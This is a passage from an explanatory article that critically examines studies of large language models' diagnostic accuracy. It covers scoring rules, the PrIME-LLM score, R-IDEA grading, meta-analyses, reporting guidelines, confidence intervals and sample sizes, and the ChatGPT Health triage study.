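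The rule also affects the contrast between early and late questions. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) gives the failure rate on final diagnosis as below 40%. If all the models had passed more than 90% of those questions under the strict rule, the limit would have been 10%, so the 90% in the hospital's announcement appears to include partial credit. The announcement then compares a lenient figure for the final diagnosis with a strict one for the differential. Comparing like with like gives a different picture:

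| | Accuracy with partial credit | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | around 75% | under 20% |
| Final diagnosis | roughly 85% to 95% | over 60% |

The models were worse at differential diagnosis by either measure. A regression in the 2026 article estimates the effect of question type across all the models, and it puts the gap at about 21 percentage points with partial credit. That gap is substantial and no smaller than in 2023, but it is much smaller than 90% success against 80% failure would suggest.

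Strict scoring has some merit, because leaving a blood clot in the lung off the list can kill the patient, and a score of 88% makes such a list look nearly perfect. But under the strict rule, wrongly including gout is just as bad as omitting the clot. The result also depends on the manual's line between diseases that are still possible and those the symptoms have ruled out, which experienced doctors could reasonably draw elsewhere. Nobody gave these questions to doctors under the same rule, so we don't know whether a good doctor would pass 90% of them or 30%. Rao and colleagues stated that they had not designed the study to compare models with clinicians.

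One proposed explanation for the failures is that models settle too early on a single answer where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't confirm this, because ticking too many diseases counts as a failure, and so does ticking too few. Counting missed and extra diseases separately would help distinguish these two kinds of failure.

### What the PrIME-LLM score adds

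Rao and colleagues worried that a model's average accuracy could look respectable even if it did badly at one stage of a case. They therefore devised the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM), which they say separates models more clearly than accuracy does and rewards balanced performance.

The PrIME-LLM score is based on a radar chart with five axes, one for each type of question: differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous. The model's accuracy on each type is a point on that axis, from 0 at the centre to 1 at the outer end, and the five points form the corners of a pentagon. The score is the area of this pentagon divided by the area of a perfect model's pentagon.

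A little geometry turns this into a formula. With equal spacing, neighbouring axes are 72° apart. If a model's accuracies on two neighbouring axes are *a* and *b*, the triangle between them has an area of ½ × *a* × *b* × sin 72°. The pentagon consists of five such triangles, and for a perfect model each has an area of ½ × sin 72°. When we divide one total by the other, the ½ and the sine cancel:

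PrIME-LLM = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

The score is therefore the mean of the products of neighbouring accuracies. If a model has the same accuracy *a* on all five types, its score is *a*², and for most realistic models the score stays close to the square of the model's average accuracy.

This explains most of the apparent gain in separation. Across the 21 models, overall accuracy ran from 0.81 to 0.90 and PrIME-LLM from 0.64 to 0.78. Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, so squaring alone would have widened the range from 0.09 to 0.15. PrIME-LLM widened it to 0.14. (The figures don't match exactly, partly because overall accuracy gives each question equal weight and PrIME-LLM gives each type of question equal weight.)

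The wider range does not help distinguish models, because random error widens with it. For accuracies around 0.85, squaring multiplies any small difference by about 1.7, whether it is a real difference between two models or a chance difference between two runs of the same model. In the team's own regressions, models built to reason step by step beat the others by 4 points on question-level accuracy and by 7 points on PrIME-LLM, which is about what we would expect from multiplying the same advantage by 1.7.

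The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Rao and colleagues cite this figure while arguing that accuracy hides important differences between models, but it is better evidence that someone choosing a model would nearly always make the same choice with either measure.

The claim about balance is easy to check with the formula. All four of these hypothetical models have an average accuracy of 84%:

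| Accuracy on the five axes, in order | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|
| 84%, 84%, 84%, 84%, 84% | 0.706 |
| 50%, 92.5%, 92.5%, 92.5%, 92.5% | 0.698 |
| 60%, 60%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.712 |
| 60%, 100%, 60%, 100%, 100% | 0.680 |

The second model is the kind that worried the researchers. Marc Succi, who led the project, told TechTarget that an average can hide very poor performance in one domain. PrIME-LLM hides it nearly as much, since a model that gets only half of one domain right scores less than 0.01 below a perfectly even one. The third model is uneven but scores higher than the even one because its two weak domains are next to each other on the chart. The fourth has the same five accuracies as the third in a different order, and scores 0.03 lower. This difference is due entirely to the arrangement of the chart, and is more than a fifth of the range between the best and worst of the 21 real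 models.

Rao and colleagues list the domains in the order of a clinical visit, which puts the two weakest domains for most models, differential diagnosis and testing, side by side. If the chart's axes follow that order, their arrangement penalises this weakness least.

The PrIME-LLM score must have been calculated from the partial-credit accuracies, without using the failure rate of over 80%. Under the formula, a model with 20% on differential diagnosis and 100% on everything else could not score above 0.68, but Grok 4 scored 0.78. The five separate accuracies are more useful for finding a model's weak spot than the area they enclose.

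### Written reasoning on the NEJM Healer cases

Multiple-choice tests can measure which diseases a model selects but not how it explains them. To assess the explanations, researchers used NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients that the journal's publisher created for teaching and assessing clinical reasoning. Each case has four stages: the first complaint and vital signs, further questions about symptoms, the physical examination, and the test results. After each stage, the reader writes a short summary, lists possible diagnoses in order and justifies them.

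Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*, used 20 of these cases to compare GPT-4 with doctors from two Boston hospitals. The patients had common complaints such as a sore throat, a headache or a cough. According to Medical Xpress' *Chatbot outperforms physicians in clinical reasoning, but also underperforms against residents* (2024), 21 attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) and 18 residents (doctors still in training) each worked through one case, while GPT-4 did all 20. On most cases, GPT-4 was therefore compared with only about one attending and one resident.

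Graders marked the answers on the Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, which educators developed to assess trainee doctors' admission notes. It awards up to 10 points across four parts: a summary that interprets the patient's problem, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the explanation of the alternatives. The table combines the medians and error rates in MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* with the counts of perfect scores that Brodeur and colleagues later published.

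| | Median R-IDEA score | Perfect scores | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 47 of 80 | 13.8% |
| Attending physicians | 9 | 28 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Residents | 8 | 16 of 72 | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest marks for reasoning but made by far the fewest reasoning errors. If the percentages refer to the same numbers of responses as the perfect scores, 11 responses from GPT-4, 10 from the attendings and 2 from the residents contained errors. These numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because the scale awards points for interpreting the case and explaining both the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. A resident who writes a short, cautious answer will lose points even if nothing in it is false, while a longer, fluent answer can earn full marks despite a mistake. GPT-4 and the doctors did about equally well at including the right diagnosis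 in their lists and ranking it highly.

Brodeur and colleagues gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, which got a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of its 80 responses. Two doctors graded the responses independently and agreed on 79. The team reused the 2024 results for GPT-4 and the human doctors, so the new round of grading covered only o1-preview, and any change in strictness between rounds would have affected the comparison. In an earlier version of the paper, they also acknowledged that o1-preview tends to be wordy, which might have raised its scores. Neither point is likely to explain a lead of 78 perfect scores to 47, let alone 28. But because nearly every response got the maximum score, the scale has little room to show whether a later model is better.

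GPT-4 did not repeat its perfect median score on another set of cases. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a pilot study of ten cases of joint and immune disease, used the same scale. GPT-4 without extra training had a median of 7.5 and the residents had a median of 7.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Different graders and instructions may account for part of the drop in GPT-4's score.

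The Healer studies also tested something similar to the early MSD questions. For each case, doctors had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, diseases so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely, such as a heart attack in someone with chest pain. Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of these o1-preview named from the first stage alone, which gave only the complaint and the vital signs. They used 18 of the 20 cases because the other two had no such diagnoses on record.

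In the median case, o1-preview named 92% of the crucial diagnoses, but in about a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer. Its results were not significantly better than those of GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. With 18 cases or fewer per group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that all of them did equally well. Brodeur and colleagues listed the lack of a clear improvement on these "crucial" diagnoses as a limitation of their results.

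Only two of the 80 responses fell short of a perfect R-IDEA score, so some of those with full marks must have left out more than a third of the diseases that a doctor should not miss. The cannot-miss count therefore adds information that the R-IDEA score lacks. Unlike the all-or-nothing rule, it does not penalise a model for including a harmless extra diagnosis, but a model could score well by naming every dangerous disease for every patient.

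### The argument for testing in stages

All these researchers wanted to see more than the final answer. A doctor has to suspect a blood clot in the lung to order the scan that would reveal it, but a chatbot given the scan report at the end of a vignette can name the clot even if it would not have raised the possibility earlier. Rao and colleagues warned that tests which reward only the correct final answer may encourage this shortcut and widen the gap between marketing claims and the skills doctors need.

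Their results give some support to the concern. If each vignette has one question on differential diagnosis and one on final diagnosis, failure rates above 80% and below 40% mean that a model failed the first and passed the second in at least 40% of its attempts. A study that scored only the final diagnosis would have counted all of these attempts as successes. The failures may not have been serious, though, because it took little to fail the first question.

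Human learners also sometimes reach a correct diagnosis through wrong reasoning, though less often. *Guessing right* examined 148 medical students' explanations of their diagnoses. The explanations were wrong for 80 of the 1,135 correct diagnoses (7%), but the figure was 30% for one case of heart failure. A correct diagnosis was usually a good sign of correct reasoning for these students, but its reliability varied by case.

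The MSD vignettes still differ considerably from a consultation. Succi told TechTarget that in the study the model "has to order its own lab test" and gets information based on those tests. In the vignettes themselves, however, the model receives the next instalment whatever it has chosen, and Mass General Brigham noted that the models received more information even after failing the differential diagnosis. A general practitioner commenting for Science Media Centre Spain thought the cases were closer to real practice than traditional multiple-choice tests. They follow the order of a real visit, but the scoring still depends on a fixed list of options written by someone else.

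In these vignettes, a model that makes an early mistake loses points only at that step. In Microsoft's exercise with the Gatekeeper, by contrast, a model that failed to ask for the decisive test had to diagnose the case without the result.

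## Specialty studies of a few dozen cases and the reviews that pool them

In most small case studies, a team from one specialty, such as ophthalmology or radiology, collects cases from its own field and tests one or a few chatbots on them. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) gathered 83 diagnostic studies published up to June 2024, of which 56 came from specialties such as radiology, ophthalmology and emergency medicine. The median study had 60 cases, and 39 studies had 50 or fewer. Researchers often draw conclusions about a whole field from such samples, and how well the samples support those conclusions varies widely.

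### Corneas, brain tumours and rashes

In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT in Corneal Disease Recognition From Slit-Lamp Photographs*, Khan and Baker (2025) showed 22 photographs of diseased corneas (the clear front of the eye) from a University of Iowa atlas to ChatGPT-4o, without patient history, and asked it to name the disease or its characteristic sign. It got 11 right, while two consultant ophthalmologists got 14 and 12. Khan and Baker concluded that its performance was "comparable to that of consultant ophthalmologists". But the 95% confidence interval around ChatGPT's 50% runs from 28% to 72%, so its true rate could be far below the consultants' or somewhat above.

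The article also reports a statistically significant difference between ChatGPT and the better consultant, but its two results tables conflict. One lists 11 correct answers for ChatGPT. In the other, the counts used for the significance tests add up to 8 correct answers in the comparison with one consultant and 10 in the comparison with the second. If ChatGPT had 11 correct answers and the better consultant had 14, that test could not have given a significant result, however the 22 answers were arranged. Either the headline score or the test must be wrong, and readers can't tell which.

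*Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT‐4.0 in Histopathological Analysis of Gliomas* (Mazzucchelli, Salzano and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. Gliomas are tumours of the brain's supporting cells, and ChatGPT named the type and grade correctly in 22 of 25 (88%). The interval runs from about 69% to 97%, but the choice of cases matters more than this uncertainty. The team at the University of Catania included only tumours with a typical appearance and laboratory markers, and two pathologists picked two images of each to show its typical features. Fifteen of the 25 were glioblastomas, so a program that answered "glioblastoma" every time would have scored 60%.

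The prompts also contained much of the answer. Six of the glioblastomas were described in writing only as glial tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene, and the reference diagnosis was "Glioblastoma, IDH-wild type", where "wild type" means unmutated. ChatGPT got all 15 glioblastomas right but only 7 of the other 10 tumours. It called two oligodendrogliomas pilocytic astrocytomas, which are usually much milder, although the text gave the chromosome change that helps define an oligodendroglioma. When the researchers gave it the descriptions without images, ChatGPT usually offered several possibilities instead of one diagnosis, and they left those runs out of the 88%.

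Mazzucchelli and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had moderate accuracy and needed significant improvement before clinical use. The data support this cautious reading of the 88% figure. The abstract's statement that accuracy varied little between tumour types is harder to accept, since the results section describes considerable variation.

For *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis*, Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel (2026) prepared 20 vignettes of children with rashes, each with a short history and one or two photographs. They dropped five, mainly because a panel of paediatricians found them too easy. ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) gave the correct diagnosis in 9 of the remaining 15 (60%), Gemini 3 in 12 (80%) and Grok 4.1 in 13 (86.7%). If all three models had also solved the five dropped cases, their scores on all 20 would have been 70%, 85% and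 90%.

Grok scored highest, but its lead over ChatGPT could be due to chance. Each model answered each vignette once, and ChatGPT and Grok differed on only six cases, with Grok right on five and ChatGPT on one. A split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time between two equally good models. Lahut and colleagues declined to rank the models and described the percentages as single-response observations. Their firmer finding is that all three models missed the child with variegate porphyria, a rare inherited disease that makes the skin blister in sunlight, though no doctor tried the same vignette for comparison.

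### Ten exam questions and a hundred paediatric cases

Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, ranked models on ten public sample questions from the American medical licensing exam, with the answer options removed. A model earned two points if its final diagnosis was correct and one if the correct diagnosis appeared only among its alternatives.

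| | Points (of 20) | Correct final diagnosis (of 10) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20 | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 9 | 55% to nearly 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| Llama 4 | 13 | 6 | 26% to 88% |

Claude's perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 69% on such questions. Gemini lost its only point by ranking the right diagnosis second on one vignette. One vignette is too little evidence to assess a model's judgment, but the researchers called this a "subtle yet important lapse in prioritization and clinical judgment". Even the largest gap, 10 against 6, rests on four questions, one of which Llama refused to answer. If two equally good models differ on four questions, all four will favour the same model one time in eight. Gjunkshi and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small, and acknowledged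 that they would need more questions to tell whether one model was consistently better. The study shows that these models could answer most of a short set of exam questions without seeing the options.

Barile and colleagues gave ChatGPT-3.5 100 paediatric case challenges in a 2024 study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge*, the model could identify the relevant organ systems but misdiagnosed 83% of the cases. The confidence interval around the 17% it got right runs from about 10% to 26%, so even allowing for chance, 100 cases are enough to show that ChatGPT-3.5 was bad at cases of this kind.

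The later article cites this result as a sign that AI may have a particular weakness in paediatrics. The sample doesn't support this inference, because Barile's cases could have been hard for reasons unrelated to the patients' age. In *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department*, the newer GPT-4o gave a completely wrong answer in only 4 of 80 cases. The two tests used different models, cases and marking schemes, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

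The number of doctors can limit generalisation more than the number of cases does. Kilci, Okyay and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, compared three OpenAI models with one emergency specialist on 100 written cases. The specialist diagnosed 92 correctly, and two of the models diagnosed 99 each. According to the abstract, the models outperformed the human expert. But the difference did not pass the stricter significance threshold that the team had set to account for multiple comparisons, and in the discussion they accordingly find no clear evidence that the models were better. Even a significant result would have compared the models with only one doctor, and another specialist might have scored 85 or 99. The three emergency doctors who wrote the cases also marked the answers.

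### A larger series from one specialty

The journal *Radiology* runs a monthly quiz for specialists called "Diagnosis Please". In *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) tested the three models on 324 of these cases, published between 1998 and 2023. They gave the models each patient's history and the written description of the scans, but not the scans. Claude 3 Opus ranked the correct diagnosis first in 54% of cases, GPT-4o in 41% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%.

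With 324 cases, each figure is uncertain by only five or six points either way. Every pair of models differed significantly on their lists of three diagnoses. In a set of 15 cases, the 13-point gap between Claude and GPT-4o would have been two cases. This study can therefore support a ranking, which the ten exam questions could not, at least for this quiz and these versions of the models.

Even with the larger sample, the scores were not comparable with those from other studies. An earlier team had tested the older GPT-4 on 313 cases from the same series and reported a score of 54%, compared with 41% for the newer GPT-4o. Sonoda and colleagues suggested that their marking may have been stricter, since the journal does not publish its criteria for a correct answer. They marked one answer wrong because it did not link a clot in a brain vein to the patient's Covid infection. The answers to all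 the cases were also online, so they could have been in the models' training data.

### What an average of many studies measures

A single study of 25 cases provides little evidence. A meta-analysis combines dozens of such studies by computing a weighted average of their results, though this may not solve the problem. Takita and colleagues obtained a pooled accuracy of 52.1%, with an interval from 47.0% to 57.1%.

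Each study's result can be thought of as the sum of three parts:

result = true rate + bias + random error

Averaging many results reduces random errors, which fall on both sides of the true rate and tend to cancel, but it does not reduce a bias that all the studies share. Suppose 25 teams each test a model on 40 cases, and the average score is 60%. Each team's score is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the average by only about 3, which gives an interval from 57% to 63%. If tidy case summaries raised every team's score by 10 points, the model's rate on ordinary medical notes would be 50%, which is outside that interval. Another 100 such studies would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 60%.

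Takita and colleagues rated 63 of their 83 studies (76%) at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or the models' undisclosed training data might have included the cases. The low-risk studies gave similar results, and the team concluded that the high-risk studies did not substantially affect its findings. This suggests that the flaws found only in the high-risk group had little effect, but the comparison can't reveal a flaw common to both groups, such as the use of edited cases, which could make both averages too high.

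The true rate also differs between studies because they test different things. The 83 studies include the early test of GPT-4 on NEJM conferences, multiple-choice tasks, and sets of as few as six cases. A statistical model that accounted for specialty, type of task and other features explained 45% of the variation between studies. The model could not include prompts because, as *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* points out, most of the studies did not report them in a standard way. The 52.1% is best understood as the average score on the tests that researchers happened to run.

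Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, found 30 studies with 4,762 cases and rated 20 of the studies at high risk of bias. The best model's accuracy for the first diagnosis ranged from 25%, in a study of two rare inflammatory diseases, to 97.8% on 45 general cases. Only 18 studies were similar enough to pool. Shan and colleagues used them to compare chatbots with clinicians, who were generally more accurate, but did not report an overall accuracy. Their I² was 77%, meaning that an estimated 77% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance.

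When a study had tested several models, Shan and colleagues kept only the one that did best. This favours the chatbots, because the best score in a small sample is often partly due to luck. If five models each have a true accuracy of 60% and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 70% on average in a test of 30 cases. The clinicians scored higher despite this bias, which makes their lead more convincing.

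*Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* includes a newer meta-analysis of 17 studies, with a pooled accuracy of 59.4% and an I² of 94.5%. The average was 65% for the older GPT-3.5 and 56% for GPT-4. These averages come from different collections of studies, and GPT-4 may have been tested on harder cases, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at eye disease. Shan's review contains three eye studies that tested both models on the same cases, and GPT-4 did better in all three.

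Pooling a narrower set of studies can reduce this mixing. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) restricted their review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, to rare diseases and searched for studies up to February 2026. Rare diseases still differ greatly, so a narrower topic helps only if the cases and tasks are also alike.

Only 17 of the 83 studies in Takita's review compared models with physicians. Physicians who had finished their training were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models, a significant difference. Trainees were 0.6 points more accurate, which was not significant, and the confidence interval runs from 14.5 points in the models' favour to 15.7 points in the trainees'. Either group could therefore be clearly better, so the result does not establish that chatbots match junior doctors, though people have read it that way. Most of the models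 in the review are also now several generations old.

### Results that stay in the drawer

A review can average only the results that researchers make public. Suppose many teams test a chatbot whose true accuracy is 60%, and the half with the lower scores decide not to publish. If each team used 25 cases, the published average would be about 68%. With 400 cases each, it would be about 62%, because scores vary less in large studies and the higher half would be only slightly above 60%. Selective publication distorts the average most when studies are small, as many in this literature are.

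Reviewers can also look for missing results by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, with large ones close to it, forming an upside-down funnel. If one side of the wide end has noticeably fewer studies, some small studies may have gone unpublished. Takita and colleagues tested their plot for asymmetry and found it (p = 0.045), which they took as a sign of possible publication bias.

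The evidence for this publication bias is modest. The p-value is only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and a funnel plot can also be lopsided because small studies used different kinds of cases from large ones. The direction of any bias is uncertain. A study is publishable if a chatbot beats doctors or if it gets 83% of children's cases wrong, so the unremarkable results in between may be the most likely to go unpublished. Reviews can recover some of the missing work by including preprints, which researchers post before a journal has accepted them, but they cannot recover tests that nobody wrote up. Takita's review included 12 preprints and Nguyen's also accepted them, whereas Shan's took only peer-reviewed articles.

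### Reporting guidelines and whether authors follow them

In Kilci's abstract, one of the models is called "ChatGPT-3.5-mini", but the methods section describes o3-mini, a much newer system from January 2025. Mistakes like this make it hard to repeat a study or place it in a review. Reviewers can also disagree about more basic facts. Takita's and Shan's teams both included Fraser and colleagues' study of emergency patients, but one team recorded 30 cases and the other 40.

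Two recent guidelines set out what authors should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM, published in July 2024, adapts an older guideline for medical prediction models to language models. It covers the origin and description of the data, the model and its prompts, and code sharing. CHART followed in 2025 and applies to studies of chatbots that give health advice, including diagnoses. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how CHART's developers consulted 531 people and settled on 12 items with 39 parts. Authors must identify the model, say when and where they queried it, explain how they developed the prompts, and define what counted as a correct answer.

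CHART also requires studies to report a sample size, including the number of independent chatbot responses. In Lahut's study of 15 children, that number is 45. None of CHART's 12 headings specifically covers case selection, which probably affected the scores in the glioma and rash studies as much as anything else did. Because both guidelines concern reporting, a team that tests a chatbot on ten questions can still comply fully.

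Compliance has been poor so far. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the review that informed CHART, covered 137 articles, 99.3% of which used closed models without giving enough information to identify the version. In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) checked 246 radiology studies against TRIPOD-LLM and a similar checklist, and compared those published before and after TRIPOD-LLM.

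| Studies that reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27% | 29% |
| Date of use | 37% | 34% |
| Full prompts | 52% | 30% |
| Number of attempts per question | 27% | 18% |

Only the fall in full prompts was statistically significant. The "after" group ends in December 2024, five months after the guideline came out, so many of its authors had probably finished their experiments before they could have read it. The table fairly describes reporting in 2023 and 2024, but its data are too early to show whether the guideline works. Some later authors do follow it. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* comes with a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist showing where each item appears in the article.

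## What a few dozen cases can show statistically

A few standard formulas show how far to trust a result from 20, 40 or 70 patients. They work only with the correct sample size, and some well-known studies have used the number of chatbot answers when the number of patients mattered more.

### The interval around a score

The simplest 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the score and the number of cases:

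p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of cases the model got right and n is the number of cases. Statisticians call this the normal approximation, because it assumes that scores from repeated samples would follow the bell-shaped normal curve. For a few dozen cases, a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 works better:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. In the test by Kanjee and colleagues, GPT-4 put the reference diagnosis first in 27 of 70 cases, so p is 0.386. The part before the ± sign is 0.413 and the part after it is 0.117. Dividing both by 1.055 gives 0.392 ± 0.111, or 28% to 50%. These 70 cases alone therefore can't show whether GPT-4 would rank the right diagnosis first in under a third of similar cases or in half of them.

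The two formulas agree closely on that result, but not on scores near 100%:

| Correct answers | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 70 | 27% to 50% | 28% to 50% |
| 35 of 36 | 92% to 103% | 86% to 99.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

An accuracy of 103% is impossible, and ten right answers do not prove that a model never makes mistakes. (The interval of 69% to 100% given earlier for Claude's ten exam questions comes from another method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary.)

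In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the normal approximation fails. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, using imaginary models whose true accuracy they had set, and checked whether each interval contained that accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's formula and a simple Bayesian method came close to the intended rate even in small tests.

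The normal approximation fails on small tests partly because it gives a confidence interval of 100% to 100% whenever a model answers every question correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will do this in about 12% of 20-question tests, and the interval will then miss the true accuracy.

### How many cases are enough

For planning a study, the simpler formula is accurate enough. Turned around, it gives the number of cases needed for a margin of d on either side of the score:

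n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

A team that expects an accuracy of about 80% needs 62 cases for a margin of error of 10 percentage points and 246 for a margin of 5, because halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. Accuracies near 50% need the most cases, 97 and 385 for the same margins. The median study in the review by Takita and colleagues had 60 cases, enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 10 to 13 points.

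Dangerous errors are rarer than wrong diagnoses, so ruling them out takes many more cases. Suppose a chatbot makes no dangerous errors in 36 vignettes. If its true rate of such errors is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)³⁶. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 8%, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 8%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit after n cases without an error at roughly 3/n, which here is 3/36, or 8.3%.

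A perfect record on 36 vignettes can't rule out that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 8% of its users, a rate that would harm many people. To bring the upper limit on that rate below 1%, a team would need about 300 cases without an error.

### Two models on the same cases

Comparing two models takes fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose model A solves 45 of 60 cases (75%) and model B solves 36 (60%). Both solve 35 cases and both fail on 14. They differ on the other 11, where A is right on 10 and B on 1. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

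Now suppose each model had been tested on a different set of 60 cases and the scores were the same. A might have scored higher because its cases were easier. By the usual test, a gap this large would occur between equally good models about 8% of the time, too often for most researchers to accept it as evidence of a difference.

A study's power is its chance of detecting a true difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. If the rates in this example were true, 80% power would require roughly 65 cases given to both models, or roughly 150 per model if each were given a separate set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for such comparisons and recommends calculating the difference between models question by question. This helps only if the same cases tend to be hard for both models, which is usually true.

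Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on the 70 conferences that both had diagnosed, and a paired test gave a p-value of 0.015 for o1-preview's lead.

### Repeated answers to the same cases

Bridges and colleagues ran every case five times, and ChatGPT-4's overall score barely changed from run to run. This shows that the score is repeatable on those cases, but not how the model would do on others, because repeating a case adds no new patients to the sample.

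The design effect measures how much information the repetition adds:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per case and ρ (rho) is the within-case correlation, which shows how alike the responses to one case are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different cases, and 1 if a model that gets a case right once always does. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 40 cases with five runs each:

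| Within-case correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 48 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size cannot exceed 50, however many times each case is run. Extra runs are still useful for measuring how much a model's answer to one patient varies, but they don't replace new patients.

The same formula applies to several questions about one patient, or to one vignette with the patient's age or sex changed. The unit of analysis, whatever a test counts as one independent observation, should match what the researchers want to draw conclusions about, which in a diagnostic study is usually the patient. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning such tests, makes this point in its title.

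Getting this wrong makes results look more precise than they are. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. (The standard error is the quantity that an interval's margin is based on.)

One common remedy is to draw whole cases at random from the set, thousands of times, and measure how much the score varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, works this way. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, also resampled whole cases. On 319 questions about medical guidelines, the ten models they tested differed by at most seven correct answers, and their intervals overlapped. The researchers treated results for individual diseases,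 which had only a few cases each, as purely descriptive.

These remedies need a reasonable number of cases. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with several questions per text, even the standard correction for grouped questions gave intervals that were too narrow.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would recommend hospital care when people needed it. *Nature Medicine* published the results as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), which became one of the best-known evaluations of the year.

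The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This produced 960 responses. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had set the correct level.

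For emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough (under-triage) in 33 of 64 responses (52%). Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported this in "more than half of cases that physicians determined required emergency care". It mentioned 60 scenarios and 960 interactions, but not that the emergency figure came from only two scenarios.

One was a worsening asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. The table also includes four emergencies that the team added later.

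| Scenario | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta (added later) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The headline figure would have been 88% if the team had written only the asthma scenario, and 16% if they had written only the ketoacidosis one. The 30 scenarios included other urgent patients, such as one with appendicitis. But for 12 of the 30, the doctors accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, so the less urgent answer did not count as an error.

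The 64 responses were not independent, because responses to the same scenario were very similar. The published counts give a within-scenario correlation of about 0.67. With 32 responses per scenario, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.67, or about 22, so the 64 responses contain about as much information about other emergencies as three independent cases would. The Wilson interval for three cases runs from about 13% to 88%, compared with 40% to 63% for 64 independent responses. The wider range is still rough, because two scenarios are too few to estimate the correlation well and were not a random sample of real emergencies.

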